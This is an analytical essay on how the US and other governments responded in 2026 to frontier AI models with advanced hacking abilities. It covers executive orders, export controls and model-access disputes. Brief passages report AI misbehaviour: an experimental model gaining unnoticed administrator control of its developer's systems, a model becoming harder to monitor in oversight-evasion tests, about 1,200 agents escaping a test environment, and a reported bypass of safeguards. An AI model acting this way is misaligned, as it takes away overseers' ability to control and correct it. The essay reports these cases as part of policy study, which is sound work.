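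Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired. Anthropic hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. But Anthropic sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the figure may not hold for the thousands the contractors had not seen.

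Mozilla's figures are more reassuring on this point because a browser maker has little to gain from exaggerating the flaws in its own product. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla also published a dozen of the bug reports behind its recent fixes, months earlier than it normally would, so that others could judge them.

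The rise from 22 to 271 overstates how much better the new model was at finding flaws. In the meantime, Mozilla had built a system that runs many copies of a model at once, tests each suspected flaw and discards false alarms. Mozilla credits both the system and the model, and it had already found many unknown flaws by running an early version of the system with Opus 4.6.

A high-severity flaw is usually not enough to break into Firefox. Mozilla classifies flaws by the kind of crash they cause and generally does not check whether an attacker could use them. In Mozilla's logs, Mythos Preview repeatedly tries a line of attack that an earlier redesign had blocked. Mozilla considered the model as capable as the best human researchers but had not seen it find anything they could not have found.

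### From the announcement to a cancelled signing

Senior officials reacted within days. In April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the model. Bessent said afterwards that "this new Anthropic model is very powerful" (Fortune, 2026). Vice President JD Vance told the heads of AI companies that they all needed to work together. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, he had grown more worried after a White House briefing on Mythos Preview. The private demonstration may have influenced him more than the public one.

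Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 17 April, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. But officials also wanted the model, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models.

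On 30 April, the administration took the strictest step of the spring by blocking Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to more companies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) called this a kind of ad hoc licensing that applied to a single model. The block limited what a developer could release, and to whom, more than anything in the order that followed.

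On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing new models before release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a second plan, under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

The next day the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Microsoft also made an agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards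 (US) and Innovation* says the British work will cover ways to test high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them.

Neither announcement mentions Mythos Preview, so these agreements may not have been a response to it. CAISI had renegotiated existing partnerships and had already completed more than 40 evaluations. A programme of that size must have started well before April, though the model may have sped up the talks.

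On 6 May Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett went much further than the agreements, saying that officials were studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) names Mythos Preview as an example of the models he had in mind. Wiles then publicly distanced the president from the idea, writing that Trump was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

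The draft that reached Trump was far milder than Hassett's proposal. Under it, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before other trusted partners got them. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing on 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

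According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Trump had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March. Sacks feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. The Standard reported that Musk denied having killed the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the order.

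Several commentators then treated the effort as over. Tech Policy Press ran a headline on 22 May saying that Trump had abandoned the proposal. On 29 May Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, described federal AI safety regulation as "on indefinite hold" and concluded that the model had failed to move the administration to binding rules. Trump signed the order four days later. Lee was right that no binding rules would follow, but an assessment of the demonstration's effect made on 29 May would have missed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had been more cautious, noting that the White House was still divided and that Bessent's faction wanted the order signed.

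### What the order does

Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking abilities reach a certain threshold. The order does not give a number for the threshold. It gave government agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set one and to develop a classified benchmark for measuring those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must consult White House advisers and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency before deciding whether a model is covered.

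The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If the model does, the developer can offer the government the 30 days of early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model next.

Just Security pointed out that the order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, although some press reports described it as a review before public release. The partners might then have the model to themselves indefinitely, which could give officials lasting influence over who may use it. Anthropic's partners, for example, had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. If they started in mid-March, a 30-day window would have opened in mid-February, and the order would not have set a date for public release.

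The order rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits, and it sets no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part. But agencies keep any powers they have under other laws, including the export controls that the government soon used against another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.

Much of the rest of the order places no limits on AI developers. It directs agencies to strengthen their own computer systems, prosecutors to prioritize crimes that involve hacking with AI, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order responds to a dangerous capability more by making potential victims harder to attack than by controlling developers.

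The May draft, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was already voluntary and had the same clause against licensing. The main change in the final text was the cut from 90 days to 30. The Washington think tank CSIS suggests in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the cut was a compromise between officials worried about security and those sympathetic to the industry. The final text also gives the Commerce Secretary a consulting role. Kahn reports that Commerce and the intelligence agencies had fought over who would lead the testing, and the NSA kept the decisive role.

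Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the order a major shift, while CSIS thought that worries about Mythos Preview had barely altered the administration's approach. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said the order does almost nothing to protect Americans, and that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned it could give officials more ways to control AI.

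Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the order with. The order was a clear change for a president who had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. But the leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies and raised formal stringency very little.

### Whether the demonstration caused the order

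The order's narrow scope is the best evidence that the demonstration mattered. Its benchmark covers only hacking ability. If officials had simply become more willing to regulate AI in general, they would probably have included other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons.

Given its history, the administration was also unlikely to have acted without a new reason. Vance had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and that December Trump had moved against state AI laws. Officials who privately wanted to review new models had more than a year to propose it, but the plans became public only in the weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

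The White House's official explanation, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is vaguer. It names no model and refers only to growing AI capabilities and the security questions they raise. This is weak evidence against a link between Mythos Preview and the order, because the White House probably did not want to credit a company it was fighting in court. Bessent's and Hassett's statements in April and May, before the order had become an embarrassment, are probably better evidence.

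Some of the groundwork predates the model. One of Axios's sources said the plan for Pentagon testing was under way before the announcement, and the White House had called for closer work with companies on cybersecurity in March. The Decoder also lists growing public concern about AI and Sacks's departure as causes of the change in policy. Sacks, a leading opponent of regulation, left in late March, days before the announcement, so the dates alone cannot separate the effect of his departure from that of alarm about the model.

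The demonstration seems to have prompted the order, while the politics around Trump seem to have determined when he signed it and how long the early-access window was. The events of 21 May offer limited evidence of this, since a few phone calls stopped the signing although Mythos Preview's capabilities had not changed that day. Trump also faced pressure from the other side. That week, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to require tests and approval for powerful models. TechCentral.ie describes Wiles and Bessent as a middle camp that wanted developers to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models, which is close to what Trump finally signed.

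Officials would probably have responded the same way without Mythos Preview, though later. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute that Kahn cites. The institute has also found that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete alone doubles every few months. Officials would therefore have faced a similar model before long, whatever Anthropic did. However, OpenAI might have presented it less dramatically, and the response might then have been slower.

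The government's treatment of the two companies also differed more than their models did. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to a wider group of trusted users than Anthropic had chosen for Mythos Preview, yet Kahn found that the government had not scrutinised the expansion of OpenAI's programme in the same way. If officials had responded to capability alone, they would have treated the two programmes alike. Anthropic was first, gave the louder warning and was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Any of these could explain the difference. A developer with a dangerous model to announce might reasonably conclude that it should let a competitor go first.

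The demonstration also made the government want to use Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that the NSA was already using it by early May, and CSIS describes other agencies scrambling to get it. In the payoff model, a regulator that counts benefits as well as harms restricts a capable developer less. That would help explain why the order was so mild despite officials' alarm.

### Whether the warning was marketing or a bid for favourable rules

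Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described a debate in April over whether Anthropic had built something that would change hacking or was hyping a fairly ordinary advance. A different accusation, that Anthropic uses warnings to get rules that suit it, predates the model. In October 2025, while still at the White House, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

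Amodei replied that month in a public statement that Anthropic agreed with much of the administration's AI policy and would prefer one national standard to many state laws. He also pointed out that the California law the company had supported exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, though the company could still have wanted to burden large rivals.

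Sacks took a different view in May 2026. The Standard reports him saying that "doomers" were using Mythos Preview to build permanent new machinery in Washington, and that pre-release reviews would solve a problem that didn't exist, because companies were already keeping such models from the public. This argument treats Anthropic's restraint as a reason to leave developers alone, but it is weaker for developers that might show less restraint.

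The lobbying over the May draft partly fits the charge of self-interest. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order while the heads of Meta and xAI spoke to Trump before he dropped it, and in Denicolò's model a firm welcomes a rule that costs its rivals more. But the order was to cover only models with the strongest hacking abilities, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have been the first to face a delay. Anthropic also lost the chance to add the partners it wanted when the White House stepped in on 30 April. If the warning was a bid for favourable rules, it had gone badly by June. One would expect the same conduct from a company that believed its own warning.

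It is easier to check whether Anthropic exaggerated than to establish why it spoke. The evidence for a leap in capability is stronger for exploiting software flaws than for finding them, because the exploit tests compared two models on the same task, whereas Mozilla had changed its tools as well as its model when it searched for flaws. OpenAI had almost caught up with Anthropic within weeks.

The thousands of flaws that Anthropic announced are therefore weaker evidence of a leap in capability than its exploit tests, though Anthropic ran those tests itself. Mythos Preview was further ahead at exploiting flaws than at finding them, which also strengthens the case for the restricted release. Mozilla found serious flaws with public models and advised other software makers to start doing the same without waiting for better ones. Defenders outside Project Glasswing could therefore still find many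 flaws, while attackers went without Mythos Preview's greater ability to exploit them.

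## The export order on Claude Fable 5 and what followed, June to December 2026

Executive Order 14409 ruled out licences for AI models, but ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Claude Fable 5. The company took the model off the market. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The requirement lasted less than three weeks and the underlying model did not change throughout, which makes the case unusually helpful for separating capability from the other things officials react to.

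### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of people working on these protections in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to miss fewer harmful requests, which meant blocking many harmless ones.

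At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason, but he cited laws that control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg report in News Times, 2026).

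Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The order did not restrict American customers, but they lost access too. The company's other models stayed on sale. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and investors now had to wonder whether it could keep its best products on the market.

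Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. MeriTalk says they operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

In his second letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick set out what Anthropic had agreed to in return. The company would look for and deal with security risks without waiting for officials to ask, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic was less free on 1 July than on 11 June, because it now had duties covering models it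 had not yet built and officials could reimpose the controls with another letter.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier in response to a reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company says the classifier blocks that method in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research.

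### What triggered the order

Capability alone does not explain the timing well. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company spent the weeks before launch testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Officials did not stop the launch, and the model's capabilities did not change between Tuesday and Friday. Officials also did not seem to think such models were any less powerful when the controls ended on 30 June. That same day, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

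The evidence about safeguards changed before the order and again before its withdrawal. Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the safeguards. Lutnick explained the withdrawal by citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for goods reaching people who should not have them.

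When the payoff model includes safeguards as a second kind of reputation, it shows how a small failure could provoke a large response. The regulator sets stringency at (1 − s)m/10, where m is perceived capability and s is the share of harm that the regulator thinks safeguards remove. If the regulator thinks safeguards remove 90 per cent of the harm from a system with a perceived capability of 8, stringency is 0.08. If a report then convinces the regulator that the safeguards remove nothing, stringency rises to 0.8. For a system with a perceived capability of 2, the same loss of confidence raises stringency only from 0.02 to 0.2.

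That would explain why officials did not also act against weaker models. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, but all of them stayed on sale. If officials had been worried only about those results, they would have had the same reason to act against the weaker models. They more likely feared what else might get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that risk depends on how capable the model is.

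Mythos 5 fits this account less well. It was always meant to run with fewer safeguards, so officials could learn little about it from a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order covered it too. It was also the first to become available again. Perhaps officials cared most about who had access, and were comfortable once they had approved the list of users. Or perhaps they wrote a broad order in a hurry and narrowed it later.

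The government has said little to clarify what prompted the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

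Anthropic, however, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The order is hard to understand if CAISI held that view before 12 June. It makes more sense if CAISI tested the old safeguards only afterwards, because officials would then have been acting on an alarming report before they had evaluated the safeguards. Anthropic is describing someone else's opinion of its own work, so its account deserves some caution.

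Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June report would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would probably make overreaction less likely, but companies would be writing the standard that officials use to judge them.

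### The Pentagon dispute as a rival explanation

Some observers thought the order had more to do with Anthropic than with its model. The company had asked the Pentagon for contract terms that would keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "any lawful purpose". In February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026) recounts this history alongside the June order in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

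The hostility had also extended to CAISI, the government body that tests AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly uneasy that he had worked at Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. A federal judge, meanwhile, called the supply-chain label "Orwellian".

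Several facts count against punishment as the main motive. The Commerce Department issued the order, and Kessler said that letters of this kind don't need the Defense Department's approval. The lawsuits over the Pentagon's label were still unresolved when the controls ended, so Anthropic did not get the controls lifted by conceding that dispute. The terms for lifting the controls all concerned security. The administration could also have kept Anthropic's best product off the market for much longer if it had been set on hurting the company.

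Distrust could still have mattered in a less deliberate way. Suppose that a report of a bypass is twice as likely when safeguards are weak as when they are strong. An official who had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic's safeguards were weak should raise it to 33 per cent after such a report. An official who disliked the company and had put the chance at 60 per cent should raise it to 75 per cent. In response to the same report, the first official might ask for more tests while the second orders a recall.

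A third suggestion was that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Kahn quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. On this view, the June order was a delayed response to the Mythos Preview announcement in April. This is probably partly right, since officials would have worried much less about a way around the model's safeguards if they had thought the model was harmless. But by June they had private briefings and test results of their own, and did not have to rely on the company's press releases.

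### GPT-5.6: a restriction without a quarrel

OpenAI had no such dispute and had signed its own contract for classified work with the Defense Department. Even so, two White House offices, which handle cybersecurity and science policy, asked the company to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request suggests that the trouble in June was not purely political.

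A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests roughly support that description. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. Sol found some of the building blocks of an attack, as well as flaws in two web browsers, but did not put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

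Around 20 companies got access to Sol when the preview began on 26 June. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so the restriction delayed OpenAI by at least 12 days. That was about 17 per cent of the 69 days between the start of the preview and 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra replaced Sol as the company's best model.

The request to OpenAI is better evidence that capability matters than the Fable 5 order, because there was no reported safeguard failure or feud to explain it. The two cases aren't independent, though. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's product, which gave it good reason to say yes. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, which suggests that fear was not its only reason for cooperating.

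Officials apparently thought the two models were similar, but they restricted them in different ways. OpenAI received a request before launch and kept some customers, while Anthropic received an order with penalties after launch and lost all of its model's customers for a time. The Pentagon dispute may have contributed to the difference, but so may the timing. Officials can easily ask a company to wait when nobody has the product yet, but they have few mild options when someone reports a way past the safeguards of a model already in use.

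Sam Altman complied but objected publicly. In an X post quoted by CNA, he wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." He had told employees that officials were approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems.

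Altman's distinction is sensible. Officials can learn from testing whether a model is safe to release. If they can also choose its customers, they can decide which businesses get a head start, and a government could misuse that power even if it judged every model correctly.

### The unpublished framework

The June executive order had called for a routine process to replace this improvisation. On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework for testing frontier models was complete, but the White House did not publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that outsiders still couldn't tell what standards companies had to meet. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

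Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing, though he accepts that no single step created the system. The administration sets the standards and decides who gets a model early and when the public can have it, and the export order showed what may happen to a company that displeases it. Conner does not claim that the action against Anthropic's models was necessarily wrong, and says another administration might have done the same. He worries that nothing in the arrangement would stop officials from giving a new model to one political party and refusing it to the other, or from favouring a company in which the president's family had invested.

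Conner asked in Lawfare in October who has access to the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. He wants Congress to give the president an explicit but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

Critics with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the executive order had in effect set up an involuntary system of prior approval. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab spoke of "a backdoor licensing regime" (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

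Officials' own statements support the critics' view that the review is hardly voluntary. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although a White House official had said that the government does not approve releases. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models and that any developer thinking of ignoring the order's process now knew this, which suggests that refusing a review could lead to export controls.

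Still, a licence normally means that nobody may sell without one, and not all the 2026 cases fit that description. Anthropic released Fable 5 when nobody had publicly approved it. GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of licensing because OpenAI waited for permission and then received it. Whether later models were licensed depends on whether a company could have launched over officials' objections, and because the reviews are secret, outsiders can't learn whether officials ever objected.

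### More capable models, lighter treatment

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the new routine. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level, the first OpenAI had placed there. Astra scored 100 per cent on the exploit test on which Sol had been competitive with Mythos Preview. In tests by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it.

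OpenAI launched Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in the company's cyber-defence programme got the model first and that OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reported Altman's statement that the model had been through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safeguards. He called the process "productive", which was warmer than the language he had used in June.

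| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 June | 26 June | 3 September |
| Hacking ability, according to the developer | Best of any model, but only without safeguards | Below "Critical" | "Critical" |
| First users | The general public | About 20 companies | Members of a cyber-defence programme |
| Known government action | Order that took it off the market for 19 days | Request that delayed its full launch by at least 12 days | Review, with no changes requested |

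Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use on 9 November, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. As in June, it kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, for organisations that apply for it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated "Critical", the same month. Both companies were thus able to release models stronger than Fable 5 to the public. Officials could still have shaped either release through private requests, which nobody would have had to disclose.

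Astra's smooth passage is striking given its problems in testing. During internal tests, an experimental version gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not notice immediately. OpenAI also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Fable 5 had been taken off the market over what looks like a smaller failure. The outcomes may have differed because OpenAI disclosed its problems together with its fixes, while officials learned of Anthropic's from another company three days after launch.

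### Whether capability or cooperation set the stringency

Capability seems to have mattered in June, when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both met restrictions while weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. But Astra was more capable than either restricted model and, as far as outsiders can tell, faced less restriction, which suggests that capability was not the only factor. Officials may restrict the strongest models of the moment most, while the level of capability that alarms them rises over time.

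Routine cooperation is one likely reason that control looked lighter by September. In June, officials had no framework or benchmark for deciding which models needed attention, and a limited launch gave them time. By September, they could test a model in advance and raise their concerns in private. Some of the control may therefore now happen earlier and out of public view.

Better safeguards may also explain why a regulator would relax as models became more capable. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The share that got through this layer therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a factor of almost five. If harm were proportional to both capability and that share, Astra would have to be almost five times as capable as Sol to be more dangerous. But OpenAI chose the test, and real attackers won't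 resemble the test set, so the figures show only that relaxing was not necessarily careless.

OpenAI also showed more restraint than before. After the July breach of Hugging Face, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until late August. It also delayed parts of Astra's release. Voluntary delays like these give a government less reason to order one.

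The breach makes the comparison between June and September harder to interpret. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes about 1,200 AI agents escaping from their test environment, which one would expect to make officials stricter. Yet the administration's next major step was the accord of 29 September, which has no penalties and names no agency to check compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Earlier that month, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had publicly called for slower development. Officials may have taken this as a sign that the companies would police themselves, or they may have preferred not to regulate. According to Tam's *United States*, the federal approach was still mostly voluntary at the end of November, and the bills that would have changed it had not become law.

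Alternatively, the export order may have made later orders unnecessary. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 19 days will submit its own models early and fix whatever officials dislike. Restrictions would then be rare because the threat worked, and a count of public orders would understate how strict the government was. Either trust or fear could have produced the quiet autumn of 2026. To tell them apart, observers would need to see a developer skip the review and launch a "Critical" model anyway, which would be risky after Kessler's testimony.

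## How other governments, outside reviewers and courts responded in 2026

The Commerce Department could take Claude Fable 5 off the market with one letter because Anthropic is an American company. Overseers elsewhere had no such option. They saw much the same announcements and test results in 2026, but their responses ranged from guidance for banks to a lawsuit demanding a freeze on new models. Most of that variation must therefore come from differences among the overseers.

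### Britain: early access and no new rules

Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute had been running the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones. The institute recorded the first completed attack on its simulated company network and continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. This gave British officials an independent opinion that the model was a step up at a time when hacking ability was already improving rapidly.

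On 15 May, just over five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The three bodies described frontier models as a "step-change in capability" and wrote that current models could already outdo a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) lists what the three bodies expect of financial firms, including the ability to detect and contain faster attacks that use AI. The statement added no new requirements but clearly signalled how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules, according to Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026).

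The British authorities used strong language about AI capabilities but placed no requirements on AI developers. They supervise banks and insurers, so they told those firms, as the likely victims, to prepare. American officials had done something similar in April, when they called the heads of large banks to a meeting about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The British statement was about frontier models in general, and its timing alone can't show how much that model influenced it.

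### The European Union's wait for access

The European Union had stronger laws than Britain but much more trouble getting access to the model. EU officials met Anthropic on 15 April to discuss their concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that by May the two sides had met four or five times and EU institutions still had no access.

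OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it was invited at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

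That threat was weaker than it sounded because the Commission could not yet use the powers. The strictest of them, a recall from the European market, also matters little to a company that isn't offering the model for general sale there. A fine based on worldwide turnover would be more persuasive.

In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* cited a person familiar with the plans, who said that any final decision would probably need the US government's approval. Days later, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its restricted-release programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*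 (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements.

They had not finished when the United States issued its export order on 12 June. On 1 July, the day the public regained access to Fable 5, the Commission confirmed that the company's invitation to ENISA had not yet resulted in "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

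CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concluded that the AI Office needs its own staff to test AI models' hacking ability, so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' own claims. It complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company, and that Washington could then close even that route overnight. In-house testers would solve only part of this problem, because they would still need access to a model.

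The Commission also launched an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, said it provides a blueprint for organising access to models, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. The plan is more plausibly a response to Mythos Preview than the AI Office's new powers are, because the AI Act had set 2 August as the starting date for those powers long before Anthropic announced the model.

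### China: general warnings

Chinese officials had even less access to the model, because Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even when they operate through other countries. They presumably had to judge the American systems from published results and from what Chinese developers could do.

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such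 an authoritative outlet.

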